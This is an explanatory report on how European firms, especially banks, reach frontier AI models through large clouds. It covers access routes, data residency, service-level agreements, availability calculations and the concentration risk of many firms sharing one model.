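# European firms' dependence on a few clouds and a few AI models, and what regulators see of it

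## What stands between a European firm and a frontier model?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Only a few companies train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A European firm that wants to use one normally rents access, and its software sends text over a network to another company's computers and receives text back. The model developer is the company that trains the model and controls its versions, safeguards and availability. Many firms buy access through a large cloud, meaning Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, rather than from the developer, often because they already have a contract and security controls there.

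A European firm that uses a frontier model depends on two layers that can fail separately. The infrastructure layer consists of data centres, chips, networks, storage and general cloud services. The model layer is everything specific to the model: its weights (the numbers that training produced), the software that runs them, the settings, the safety filters, and the developer's decisions about all of these. A model can stop working or be withdrawn from sale while every data centre keeps running. How often that happens, and whether the financial regulators who now oversee large clouds would notice, depends on who controls each step between the firm and the model.

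### One request, from the bank to the chips and back

A bank's lending system might use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, to summarise a loan file. It might reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that sells access to models from several developers.

The bank's own software writes a request containing the text of the file, an instruction, and the exact name of a model. Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (Opus 4.6 and earlier)* gives one such name as "us.anthropic.claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929-v1:0". The prefix "us" sets the part of the world where the request may run, and "20250929" is the date of the model version. A version is one fixed release of a model, and a later one may summarise the same loan file differently. The bank can choose only from the versions still on offer, and Anthropic regularly retires old ones.

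AWS then checks whether the system making the request is allowed to use that model. The bank's administrators set these permissions, and AWS enforces them through the same identity service that controls access to the bank's other cloud resources. A fault in that service or a mistaken permission stops the request before it reaches any model.

The firm's request goes to an address in a cloud region, a named group of data centres such as Frankfurt or Stockholm, but the model may run elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*, Bedrock's global endpoints send each request to any available region, while regional endpoints keep it in one place and cost 10 percent more. In the EU, only Stockholm and Ireland offer direct single-region processing. A bank that sends its requests to Frankfurt can keep them within a European group of regions, but not within Frankfurt.

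Microsoft similarly lets Azure customers choose between processing anywhere, in one region, or in an EU "data zone", which in May 2026 also included Norway and Switzerland. Microsoft may add regions to the zone without notice. Customers can easily mistake a European endpoint for a guarantee of European processing. InfoQ (2026) reported that Anthropic's models "hosted by Azure" had an endpoint in Sweden, but their deployment type allowed processing anywhere, including the United States.

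The next constraint is the rate limit, a ceiling on how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a customer may send per minute. Bedrock's default for Claude is 2 million input tokens a minute. If a loan file runs to 25,000 tokens, a bank could submit 80 files a minute and would need almost nine days to reread a million. AWS enforces the limit, but Anthropic has a say in increases beyond 5 million. A rate limit also doesn't guarantee capacity. Anthropic describes the limits on its own interface as maximum allowed usage, "not guaranteed minimums".

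Safety filters screen both the request and the answer. Anthropic equips several of its models with classifiers, which automatically detect content such as help with cyberattacks or dangerous laboratory methods, and it sets these safeguards separately for each model. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a classifier blocks a request, the customer receives an ordinary response with HTTP code 200, which signals success, and a field marked "refusal", and the text may be empty. Harmless life-science work can trigger the biology filter, so a bank's request about a biotechnology company's loan file might return no text, and a banking system that checked only for error codes would record a success. AWS also runs its own abuse checks and may suspend a customer's access to a model if the customer breaks the terms or doesn't answer its questions, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock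 abuse detection*.

The remaining part is the system that computes the answer. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) describes one such system at Microsoft. A gateway receives the request. A load balancer checks which machines are healthy, groups requests into batches and sends them to machines with free capacity. An inference engine, the program that loads the model's weights, then generates the text on clusters of graphics chips. Separate controls hold the system's settings, including how traffic is divided between machines, so an operator can alter the service without changing the weights or the hardware.

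On Bedrock, AWS operates the model. According to AWS's *Data protection*, Anthropic delivers the model and AWS copies its software into accounts that Anthropic cannot access. The finished summary returns through the same chain to the bank's system, which files it for a loan officer.

### Where the infrastructure ends and the model begins

Login, regions, networks and chips belong to the infrastructure layer, while the model version, the inference engine and the safety filters belong to the model layer. Ranganathan and colleagues made nearly the same division when they classified faults in Microsoft's service. They counted bad machines and storage trouble as infrastructure failures, and had separate categories for model configuration (invalid weights, for example) and for the inference engine (crashes, timeouts, memory leaks). Their last category, operational failures, covers faulty rollouts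 and missing alerts, which can occur in either layer. The division is sometimes unclear. For example, they class a shortage of computing capacity as an infrastructure failure and an engine that exhausts its resources as an engine fault, but a customer might see the same error from both.

AWS operates both layers of Bedrock, and Anthropic's staff have no access to the machines, but Anthropic still sets conditions on the use of its models. For two of them, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, customers must allow human review of their text. AWS carries out the review and keeps the text for up to 30 days. AWS's *Data retention* explains that if a bank has set its account to forbid retention, Bedrock lists these models as "unavailable" and rejects the request. Anthropic decides who is eligible for an exemption, and without one the bank cannot use either model, even though all the hardware and software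 works.

### Three access routes, and what the customer signs

An access route is the contractual and technical path to a model. The shortest route is through the developer's own interface. A bank, for example, opens an account with Anthropic, accepts its Commercial Terms of Service and Usage Policy, and pays it directly. The developer is then responsible for everything from the login to the serving software, even if it rents the data centres.

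The second route is a large cloud's model service, which comes in two forms that a purchasing department could easily confuse. In one, the cloud operates the model, as with Claude in Amazon Bedrock and OpenAI's models on Azure. The bank's main contract is with the cloud, but the bank is still bound by the developer's rules. AWS advises public-sector customers to confirm that the model provider's acceptable use policy permits their purpose before they build anything.

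In the other form, the bank logs in and pays through the cloud, but the developer operates the model. A customer of Claude Platform on AWS first accepts Anthropic's End User License Agreement, the AWS Privacy Notice and the AWS Customer Agreement, then Anthropic's Commercial Terms and Usage Policy, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*. Claude in Microsoft Foundry, Azure's model service, works the same way, and Microsoft states that Anthropic "operates the inference and is the data processor and SLA provider". Google Cloud sells Claude in both forms, one "Google managed" and one "Anthropic managed".

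The distinction matters to buyers. Gregor Beuster, an engineer quoted by InfoQ, expected Anthropic's role as operator on Azure to "ruffle some feathers in German enterprise", where OpenAI's models are much easier to get approved. The table shows who does what when a bank uses Claude directly or through AWS.

| | Anthropic's own interface | Claude Platform on AWS | Claude in Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
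| Checks the login | Anthropic | AWS | AWS |
| Runs the serving software | Anthropic | Anthropic | AWS |
| Manages rate limits | Anthropic | Anthropic | AWS |
| Processes prompts and answers | Anthropic | Anthropic | AWS |
| Sends the bill | Anthropic | AWS | AWS |
| Sets the model's safeguards | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, with AWS's abuse checks added |

The third route is a software product with the model built in. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word and Excel, can use Claude. The customer signs Microsoft's Product Terms and Data Protection Addendum, and Anthropic is a subprocessor, a company that handles customers' data on Microsoft's behalf. When Microsoft introduced this arrangement in January 2026, it left Anthropic's models switched off by default in the EU and the UK, and excluded them from its commitment to process data within Europe. An administrator at the bank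 can switch them on. Microsoft writes the request sent to the model, and the bank can choose only among the models Microsoft offers.

### What an availability percentage promises

Availability is the share of time, or of requests, for which a service works. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for 8.76 hours a year, or 43 minutes in a 30-day month. At 99.5%, it is down for 43.8 hours a year, or 3.6 hours a month. Downtime adds up when a firm needs several services at once. If the login and the model each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, the bank has both 99.8% of the time and loses about 17.5 hours a year.

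A service-level agreement (SLA) is the part of a contract that sets an uptime figure and what the supplier owes for missing it. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023) sets 99.9% uptime per region per month. If uptime falls below that, the customer can get 10% of the month's Bedrock charges in the region as a credit against future bills. The credit rises to 25% below 99% and to 100% below 95%. To claim it, the customer has to provide logs that document the errors. Unless the customer has negotiated other terms, the credit is the only remedy, so a bank whose lending desk stood idle for a day would not be compensated for the lost business.

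The availability formula also leaves out some failures and dilutes others. AWS splits the month into five-minute intervals, measures the share of requests in each that did not return a 500 error (a server-side failure), and averages the results. An interval without requests counts as fully available. If the bank uses the model for eight hours on each of 22 working days and loses five of those hours to an outage, it loses 2.8% of its working time. Over a 30-day month, the formula still gives 99.3% availability, and the credit is 10%. A request rejected at the rate limit normally returns code 429, and a blank refusal returns 200, so neither lowers the score.

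AWS also excludes failures caused by "underlying software that leads to repeated model crashes or an inoperable model". If read broadly, that clause removes much of the model layer from the guarantee.

Other sellers promise different things, and the promise often depends on paying for reserved capacity:

- Anthropic gives standard requests on its own interface only "best-effort availability", and no longer sells the tier that had a 99.5% target, according to Anthropic's *Service tiers*.
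- OpenAI offers a 99.9% SLA to enterprise customers who buy capacity in advance for one model snapshot, its word for a fixed version. The offer in OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers* covers only models older than GPT-5.6.
- AWS launched reserved capacity for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a 99.5% target, as announced in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock introduces Reserved Service tier* (2025). The figure is lower than the one in Bedrock's general SLA, and a target does not by itself entitle the customer to compensation.

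Published availability figures are only a rough guide to what one bank will experience. OpenAI averages the figures on its status page over all tiers, models and error types, and warns that an individual customer's availability may differ.

### Single points, common causes and silent failures

A single point of failure is a component whose failure stops the whole service because nothing can take its place. If a bank's lending system can call only one model, and the bank has no second model or manual procedure ready, that model is a single point of failure, however many data centres the cloud has.

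Engineers usually respond by adding a spare. If two services are each down 0.1% of the time and their failures are independent, both will be down together for only about 32 seconds a year. The failures are not independent when one event can disable both services, which is called a common-cause failure. Amazon Bedrock has two kinds of endpoint for calling models, and both use the same inference engine, according to AWS's *Inference endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*. A bank that kept the second endpoint as a spare would have some protection against a fault in the first, but a fault in the shared engine would affect both.

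In a silent failure the service still answers normally, but the answers are wrong, worse or altered. Loud failures, by contrast, produce error codes and set off alarms (Pandey and Singh, 2026, *Failure Atlas*). Pandey and Singh found a silent failure while testing a gateway, software that passes requests on to several developers' models. Two processes read the same conversation history at once, and each added its own part and wrote the result back, so the second overwrote the first. Parts of the conversation vanished, yet every request returned the success code 200. Only two of the five entries in their catalogue are silent, so it shows that such faults occur but not how common they are. If a similar fault dropped a page of the loan file, the bank would receive a fluent summary on time, but it would leave out a missed payment, and the loan officer would have to open the original file to find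 it.

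## Why do European firms reach frontier models through large clouds?

A bank that already runs its systems on AWS can usually get access to Claude faster through Amazon Bedrock than by opening a new account with Anthropic. Rules about where data may go and existing spending commitments to the cloud provider often favour the same choice. There seems to be no public count of how many European firms use each route, so the claim that most of them buy access through large clouds rests on indirect evidence.

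### A supplier the bank has already checked

When a bank takes on a new technology supplier, its buyers negotiate the terms, its lawyers examine how the supplier handles personal data, and its security staff review the supplier's controls. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, also requires the bank to assess the supplier before signing and to keep a register of its technology contracts. If AWS is already in the register, the bank can treat Bedrock as one more service from a supplier it knows. It still has to assess the new use, but it has already done most of the negotiation.

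Microsoft says corporate AI projects stall mostly over procurement, governance, networking and data rather than model quality. Microsoft gains if buyers agree, but Belling (2026), a central bank official, expects something similar in *Scaling AI in Czech finance*. He writes that in a market as small as the Czech one, many financial institutions will rely on shared platforms, cloud services and other companies' models. But he warns that dependence on a few providers can quickly become a continuity risk, and he wants banks to have exit plans.

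A cloud contract saves a firm less work on Microsoft Foundry than on Amazon Bedrock, because Anthropic still handles the data on Foundry. In *Clarification Need*, a customer, Meyer (2026), asked on Microsoft's question-and-answer site what Anthropic kept and whose terms governed it. A bank in his position would still have to review Anthropic, whereas on Bedrock its existing review of the cloud provider covers more of the supply chain.

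### Logins, logs and money already promised

Bedrock uses the bank's existing AWS permissions, so administrators who shut down the lending system can withdraw its access to the model and its databases in one place. AWS's activity log, CloudTrail, records calls to Bedrock alongside those to other AWS services, so the security team can look for misuse in records it already watches. Model developers also offer login and audit tools, but the bank has to connect them to its own.

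The money a firm saves by buying a model through a cloud can matter more than the convenience. Large customers often promise a cloud provider a minimum amount of spending in return for a discount, and pay the shortfall if they use less. Suppose a bank has promised AWS €10 million this year and is on course to use only €9 million. If it buys €600,000 of model use through Bedrock, and all of that counts towards the minimum, its total bill stays at €10 million. If it buys the same use from the developer, it pays €600,000 more. A bank that expects to exceed its minimum anyway does not save money this way.

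OpenAI's models cost the same on Amazon's Bedrock as from OpenAI, and their use counts towards customers' existing AWS spending commitments, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI models now available on Amazon Web Services*. Such commitments also make a cloud harder to leave, which is part of the lock-in that the European Commission has examined under the Digital Markets Act.

The developer pays the cloud for helping with the sale. In 2025 Anthropic paid Amazon and Google about 16% of what it earned through them, or $351 million in all, according to a Reuters calculation from a draft of Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, reported in Chinese by 龙 in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. Anthropic therefore has a reason to sell directly where it can. It has increasingly offered large customers cheaper tokens in exchange for multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's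 S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. A bank with such a contract, like a bank with a cloud commitment, has an incentive to use what it has already promised to pay for.

### Where the text may go

Many European firms want their data to stay in the EU, a requirement called data residency. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, sets conditions for processing personal data elsewhere, and a firm that keeps its data in the EU doesn't have to meet them. The GDPR also requires a firm to have a written agreement with any company that processes personal data on its behalf. A bank has normally signed one with its cloud provider, and that agreement may already cover models the provider runs itself.

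AWS's *Regional availability by models* recommends routing Bedrock requests within a group of regions for laws such as the GDPR, and within a single region for the strictest rules. Google Cloud similarly lets customers keep Claude requests in one region, such as Belgium, or use an EU "multi-region", which spreads them over several European regions to avoid depending on any one.

These requirements can determine which model a firm uses, as well as where the firm buys it. InfoQ reported that Thomas Walawgo, an IT architect in outpatient cancer care, wrote that his organisation uses OpenAI's models on Azure because it needs guaranteed processing in the EU. He wanted to know whether Claude on Azure would offer the same guarantee.

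Anthropic's marketing gave European firms a misleading reason to reach Claude through Microsoft's cloud. In May 2026, *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* told European customers that they could choose country-specific deployment through AWS, Google or Microsoft Foundry. A month earlier, Sondre (2026), a customer writing on Microsoft's site, had pointed out that Anthropic hosted Claude in Foundry on its own infrastructure, and that its compliance page listed Europe as "Coming 2026". The models later moved to Azure, where customers could choose between global processing and a US data zone, according to Verdict. In July, InfoQ found that the compliance page still gave no firm date for Europe.

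OpenAI's frontier models on AWS had the same limitation. AWS first offered them in a limited preview in April 2026 (*Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)*, 2026), and The Decoder later found them only in US regions. In August, AWS added two routing options for GPT-5.6, one worldwide and one within the US, but neither guarantees that a request stays in the EU (*Amazon Bedrock expands API support and introduces Cross Region Inferencing*, 2026).

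OpenAI's open-weight models, whose weights are published so that others can run them, reached AWS's European regions much earlier than its frontier GPT models. AWS made them available in Stockholm, Ireland and Milan in September 2025, according to its *OpenAI open weight models expand to new regions on Amazon Bedrock* (2025). In October it added them in Frankfurt, along with the Qwen3 models of the Chinese company Alibaba, according to its *DeepSeek, OpenAI, and Qwen models available in Amazon Bedrock in additional Regions* (2025). These models are less capable than their developers' best, but a firm with strict data-residency rules could use them in Frankfurt before it could use a frontier GPT model anywhere on AWS.

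The table shows the position on the dates given. Several entries have changed within months, so a buyer would need to check them again.

| Cloud | Models | Where the model runs | Processing in the EU | As of | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Anthropic's Claude | AWS | Yes | April 2026 | Sondre |
| AWS | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | AWS | Not guaranteed by the global or US routing | August 2026 | AWS |
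| AWS | OpenAI's open-weight models | AWS | Yes: Frankfurt, Stockholm, Ireland, Milan | October 2025 | AWS |
| AWS | Alibaba's Qwen3 | AWS | Yes: Frankfurt | October 2025 | AWS |
| AWS | Amazon's Nova 2 Lite | AWS | Yes, within a group of regions | March 2026 | AWS |
| Azure | OpenAI's GPT models | Azure | Yes, by a customer's account | July 2026 | InfoQ |
| Azure | Anthropic's Claude | Azure, operated by Anthropic | No guarantee yet | July 2026 | InfoQ |
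| Google Cloud | Anthropic's Claude | Google Cloud | Yes | April 2026 | Sondre |
| Google Cloud | Google's models | Google Cloud | Depends on the model; locations include France, Germany and the Netherlands | Undated | Google Cloud |

The table omits GPT models on Google Cloud. City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* lists Google among the clouds that sell GPT models, but doesn't specify which models or regions.

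### Scarce machines and shared owners

Frontier models need large numbers of specialised chips, and demand often exceeds supply. A firm that buys from the developer still uses the clouds' machines because, as Kahn explains, cloud companies own the data centres and chips that Anthropic's models run on. Buying through a cloud gives the customer another way to ask for capacity. According to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*, the bank asks Google to raise its quota for the version of Claude that Google runs. A cloud can also move requests away from a crowded region. Google's global endpoint, for example, can send traffic from Iowa to Belgium when Iowa is full.

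A European bank can use only part of this flexibility. If it requires processing in the EU, it can't use the spare machines in Iowa, and if it requires a single region, it can't use those in the rest of Europe either. It is also unclear whether a cloud's customers get machines more easily than a developer's direct customers do. According to 龙, Anthropic warned in its draft prospectus that the clouds can see its prices and commercial terms, and that this might influence how they allocate computing capacity and promote its models. That would give a cloud some power over both its own customers and the developer's direct customers.

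The cloud providers have also invested in the companies whose models they sell. Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by the end of June 2026, and Google has an option to buy up to $10 billion of shares when Anthropic goes public, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Amazon's stake was worth about $74 billion on paper, according to Fortune (2026), at a valuation that Anthropic has since far exceeded. Amazon has also committed $50 billion to OpenAI, $15 billion of it immediately, according to Chizhik's *OpenAI Models on AWS* (2026).

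*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has in turn promised at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft for computing, which it owes whether or not it uses the capacity. Amazon can therefore benefit in three ways when a customer buys Claude through Bedrock: it keeps a share of the price, its stake in Anthropic may gain value, and Anthropic gets revenue to pay its AWS bill.

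These investments don't give the cloud companies control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US securities regulator in October, the shares Google may buy are Class N stock, which carries no votes except where the law requires them. Amazon's recent purchases were non-voting too. The investments help explain why clouds offer and promote these models, but a European bank buys them there mostly because of the contract, the data rules and the money it has promised to spend.

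### Do most European firms buy this way?

Most European firms don't use AI at all, so the question applies only to a minority. About 20% of EU enterprises used some form of AI in 2025, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) puts the share at 8% in 2023 and 13% in 2024, in a report for the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the EU's financial system. In 2024 more than a quarter of Danish and Swedish firms used AI, but fewer than 4% of Romanian and Bulgarian ones. Eurostat's figures include many older and simpler kinds of AI, and they miss employees who use a chatbot without their employer's approval. They also don't show who supplied the model.

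The claim is more sensible if it covers only firms that use frontier models, and cloud market shares make that version plausible. In 2025 the analyst firm Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google took about 70% of European spending on cloud infrastructure, against 15% for all European providers together. The European providers are growing but remain a fraction of the size of the three, according to Euronews' *Can Europe's tech firms really replace Amazon, Google and Microsoft?* (2026). A firm that starts using a frontier model is therefore likely to have a contract with one of the three. But these shares count spending on storage, computing and other services, so they don't measure how firms buy models, and a firm might keep all its data on Azure and still buy Claude from Anthropic.

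The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) asked British financial firms about their suppliers more directly in a 2024 survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*. The three most common cloud providers accounted for 73% of mentions of cloud providers, and the three most common model providers for 44% of mentions of model providers. Model supply was less concentrated than cloud supply, at least then, when many firms were still experimenting. The survey covers only Britain, and because it counted cloud and model providers separately, it does not show how many firms reached a model through a cloud.

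Anthropic's prospectus comes closest to measuring how firms reach frontier models. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, EconoTimes reported. Total revenue was $41 million in 2023 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. Marketplaces therefore brought in about $7.8 billion in those six months.

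That is slightly less than half, but the total includes subscriptions, many of them from individuals. Kahn puts the revenue from business customers who pay by use at about $13.1 billion. If all the cloud sales belong to that group, which seems likely but isn't certain, about 60% of that revenue came through a cloud marketplace. So "most" is probably right for Anthropic's business customers worldwide, measured in dollars.

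That may not be true if one counts firms rather than revenue, or looks only at Europe. In 2025 two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of Anthropic's revenue, according to 龙, so the choices of a few very large buyers can move the total. The US made up nearly two-thirds of sales that year, according to another Chinese report on the draft, 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌，招股书揭示估值2万亿美元的Anthropic“云计算大厂依赖症* (2026). Customers outside the US could have bought entirely through clouds, or entirely directly, and the worldwide share could still have been 47%.

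The revenue split also shows who made the sale, not who ran the model. OpenAI's revenue can't supply the missing information, because OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales through partners such as Microsoft, while Anthropic records the full price, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). A $100 sale through a cloud can therefore appear as $100 in Anthropic's accounts but as much less in OpenAI's.

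### Firms that buy directly or run their own

On the same assumption about cloud sales, about 40% of Anthropic's business use, or $5.3 billion in six months, did not go through a cloud marketplace, so direct contracts are common, at least worldwide. Data residency requirements don't always prevent firms from buying directly either. OpenAI began offering data residency in Europe to customers of its own interface in February 2025, more than a year before AWS sold OpenAI's frontier models. A firm that has no large cloud contract, or that wants a developer's newest features first, may have little reason to go through a cloud.

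Some European banks have turned to Mistral, a French developer. BNP Paribas signed an agreement in 2024 for access to Mistral's commercial models across its business lines, and HSBC announced in December 2025 that it would run Mistral's models on its own systems. A bank that runs the models itself no longer sends its loan files to a large cloud or an American developer. These contracts show that European banks have another way to buy AI. They do not show that banks can get a frontier model that way, because Mistral's models have not matched the best from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Mistral also sells through the large clouds, so a firm that chooses it may still be buying from Amazon or Microsoft.

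A firm can also download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines, which may serve as a fallback if its main model fails. The firm then decides when to change versions. But it has to buy or rent chips, keep the software running and provide its own safety filters, and it pays for the machines even when they are idle. A bank that summarises a few hundred loan files a day might struggle to justify the cost.

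The open-weight models that AWS offers in Frankfurt and Stockholm spare the bank that expense, but the bank then depends on a large cloud again. Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, expects this dependence to last. In one of his four scenarios for the AI market, models become cheap and interchangeable, and Europe's lack of frontier developers is no longer a disadvantage. Even then, AI in Europe still runs on the large clouds' infrastructure and on hardware made elsewhere.

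## Does using a second cloud remove the single point of failure?

A bank that worries about an AWS outage can sign a second contract with Google Cloud and use Anthropic's Claude through both. If AWS's login service fails, the bank sends its loan files to Google instead. But if Anthropic withdraws the model or releases a version with a serious flaw, the second contract doesn't help, because both clouds sell the same model. A second cloud therefore removes the cloud provider as a single point of failure, but the model remains one. How much protection the bank gains depends on how often the clouds and the model fail, and on how many of the model's failures reach both clouds.

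### Downtime with one cloud, two clouds and two models

As an illustration, suppose each cloud works 99.9% of the time and the model layer 99.5%. AWS uses the same two percentages in its promises for Bedrock, but neither describes one layer on its own. Suppose also that the clouds fail independently, that every model-layer fault affects both clouds, and that the bank switches between them instantly.

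Let the availability of a cloud be c = 0.999 and that of the model layer be m = 0.995. A bank with one cloud needs both layers at once, so its service works c × m, or about 99.4%, of the time. It is down for about 52 of the 8,760 hours in a year.

If the bank uses two clouds but the same model, it needs the model layer and at least one cloud to be working. Both clouds are down together (1 − c)² of the time, which is one millionth. The model layer is still down 0.5% of the time, so the bank loses about 44 hours a year. The second cloud saves it less than nine hours a year, and a third would save about 31 seconds more. Making the model layer as reliable as the cloud would help far more, since the bank would then lose only 17.5 hours a year with a single cloud.

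The result changes if the second cloud supplies a different developer's model. Each path (one cloud and one model) is down for u = 1 − cm, or 0.6% of the time. If the paths fail independently, both are down at the same time for u² of the time, or 19 minutes a year.

| Arrangement | Share of the year lost | Downtime a year |
|---|---|---|
| One cloud, one model | u = 1 − cm | about 52 hours |
| Two clouds, same model | 1 − [1 − (1 − c)²]m | about 44 hours |
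| Two clouds, two independent models | u² | about 19 minutes |
| Two clouds, two models, 10% of each path's downtime shared | βu + [(1 − β)u]², with β = 0.1 | about 5.5 hours |

The last row drops the assumption of independence, and the downtime rises about seventeenfold.

### Why independence is the weak assumption

The share of time that both paths are down is u times the chance that the second is down when the first is. If the paths fail independently, that chance is still 0.6%. There are several reasons to expect it to be higher.

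The two models may run in the same data centres, since AWS sells both Claude and GPT. The bank may also send all its requests through one gateway of its own, and if that fails, it can reach neither model. If Claude goes down, its customers may switch to GPT within minutes and exhaust GPT's capacity just when the bank needs it. Outages of AI services overlapped in September 2026, though that may have been a coincidence.

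Some shared causes of failure aren't technical. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that a court decision about copyrighted or private training data could make a provider's models unusable. If several developers trained on similar material, one ruling might affect them all. A single government order might also do so.

Reliability engineers account for shared causes with the beta-factor model, a simple method they first used for nuclear power plants in the 1970s. It splits the share of time each path is down, u, into two parts. A fraction β comes from causes that disable both paths together, and the rest comes from causes that affect one path alone. The bank loses its service while a shared cause disables both paths, which is βu of the time, or while two separate faults overlap, which is [(1 − β)u]² of the time.

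If β is 10%, both paths are down together for about 5 hours and 15 minutes a year because of shared causes, and for another 15 minutes by coincidence. When the first path is down, the second is also down about 10.5% of the time, compared with 0.6% if their failures were independent. Adding a third model would help little if the same causes disabled it too, because it could reduce only the 15 minutes of coincidental downtime.

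The total depends heavily on β, rising from 50 minutes of lost service a year at 1% to 26 hours at 50%. The formula also covers the bank that buys one model from two clouds. For that bank, β is about 83%, because failures in the model layer cause about five-sixths of each path's downtime and are assumed to take both paths down.

### How many model faults reach both clouds?

That assumption is probably too pessimistic. AWS runs its own copy of Claude's serving software for Bedrock, and Google runs another for the version it manages. If AWS's inference engine crashes, or an AWS engineer enters a wrong setting, Google's customers may notice nothing. Both are model-layer faults as defined here, but each affects only one access route.

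A second cloud does not help when a fault affects the model on every cloud. A flaw in the weights is present in every copy. A developer's decision to retire a version, tighten a safeguard or withdraw a model can also apply everywhere. This happened in June 2026, when a US export-control directive led a developer to suspend access to two models, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026).

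Let s be the share of model-layer downtime that hits both clouds at once. The bank's total downtime is then roughly s(1 − m) + [(1 − c) + (1 − s)(1 − m)]². The first term is the shared downtime, and the second is downtime from separate faults that happen to coincide.

| Share of model-layer downtime that hits both clouds (s) | Downtime a year with two clouds and the same model |
|---|---|
| 100% | about 44 hours |
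| 50% | about 22 hours |
| 20% | about 9 hours |
| 0% | about 19 minutes |

If s is 20%, buying the same model from a second cloud cuts the bank's downtime from 52 hours to 9. That is not much worse than the 5.5 hours it might get with a second developer's model, and the bank doesn't have to rewrite and retest its instructions for a model that behaves differently. If s is close to 100%, the second contract does little to reduce downtime.

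The share also depends on which products the bank buys. Anthropic operates both Claude Platform on AWS and Claude in Microsoft Foundry, so a bad software update by Anthropic could disable both. A bank that combines Bedrock with Google's managed version has two operators, so it should see fewer shared faults, even though all four products offer Claude.

A firm can't estimate s or β from availability percentages alone. It has to compare the times at which each route failed. Suppose each of two routes failed ten times in a year, for about equally long, and one of those failures hit both. The best estimate of β would be 10%, but with so few events, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 45%. In the example with two developers, that range corresponds to losing between about half an hour and about 23 hours of service a year.

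Yearly averages are also a poor guide to rare, long interruptions. If a developer withdrew a model for three weeks, the bank would lose 504 hours, more than the model layer's total downtime over eleven years in the example. The bank might see no such withdrawal for a decade and conclude from its own records that the model layer was very reliable.

The calculation leaves out silent failures, because a bank normally switches clouds only when it receives errors or no answer. Sending the same file to the other cloud as a check may not help, since the same version of the model is likely to make the same kind of mistake there.

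### Ten banks and one model

A shared model matters more for a whole sector than for any single bank. Leaving cloud failures aside, suppose ten banks each use a model that is down 0.5% of the time. Each bank loses about 44 hours of service a year, so the ten together lose 438 hours, whether they all use one model or each uses a different one.

The timing is very different. If the banks use ten models that fail independently, three or more banks are without one at the same time for less than eight minutes a year. If they all use the same model, all ten are without it for 44 hours. (The first case is out of reach for frontier models, since there aren't ten developers of them.)

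A borrower can apply to another bank when one bank's lending desk stops, but largely loses that option when ten stop together. If the banks use the model to check payments for fraud, all ten must decide at the same time whether to hold payments or let them through unchecked. No bank can see this risk in its own availability figures, which are the same whether it stops alone or with the others.

Banks that share a model may also make the same mistakes even when it is running normally. Cecchetti and colleagues argue that institutions relying on a few underlying models would have correlated exposures and react more similarly to a shock. They compare this with reliance on a limited set of credit-scoring models. If a shared model misjudges a type of borrower, for instance, several banks might refuse the same people credit.

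For now, an outage across the sector would probably slow work more than disrupt markets. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said in a speech in autumn 2026 that most current uses of AI involve limited autonomy, The Brussels Times reported. In a survey that year, only 5% of asset managers said they gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades. A bank can usually wait a few hours for a loan summary, but it has less time to restore a process if an AI agent has taken it over and the staff who used to run it have moved to other work.

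### Dependence the bank cannot see

Banks can share a model without knowing it. For example, one bank might use Claude through Amazon Bedrock. A second might keep its systems on Azure and buy complaints software from a small vendor that calls Claude through Google Cloud. A third might have switched on Claude in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Their main contracts are with AWS, the small vendor and Microsoft, so they appear to have no supplier in common. If Anthropic withdrew the version of Claude that all three products used, all three banks would have a problem on the same day.

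Banks can learn of some of these links through data protection rules. Under the GDPR, a vendor that processes personal data for a bank needs the bank's permission to pass the data to another company, and vendors usually publish a list of such subprocessors. Anthropic appears on Microsoft's list for Copilot. But if a vendor uses Claude through Bedrock, Anthropic doesn't handle the data, so the vendor's list can include AWS and omit Anthropic, and the bank may not learn from it that the vendor relies on Anthropic's model.

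Even a complete list would only name the companies that may handle data. The bank would still need to know which software functions stop working without the model, whether the vendor has a fallback, and when the vendor changes models. A bank might choose GPT as the backup for a lending system that runs on Claude, then find that its vendor had moved the complaints software from GPT to Claude to save money.

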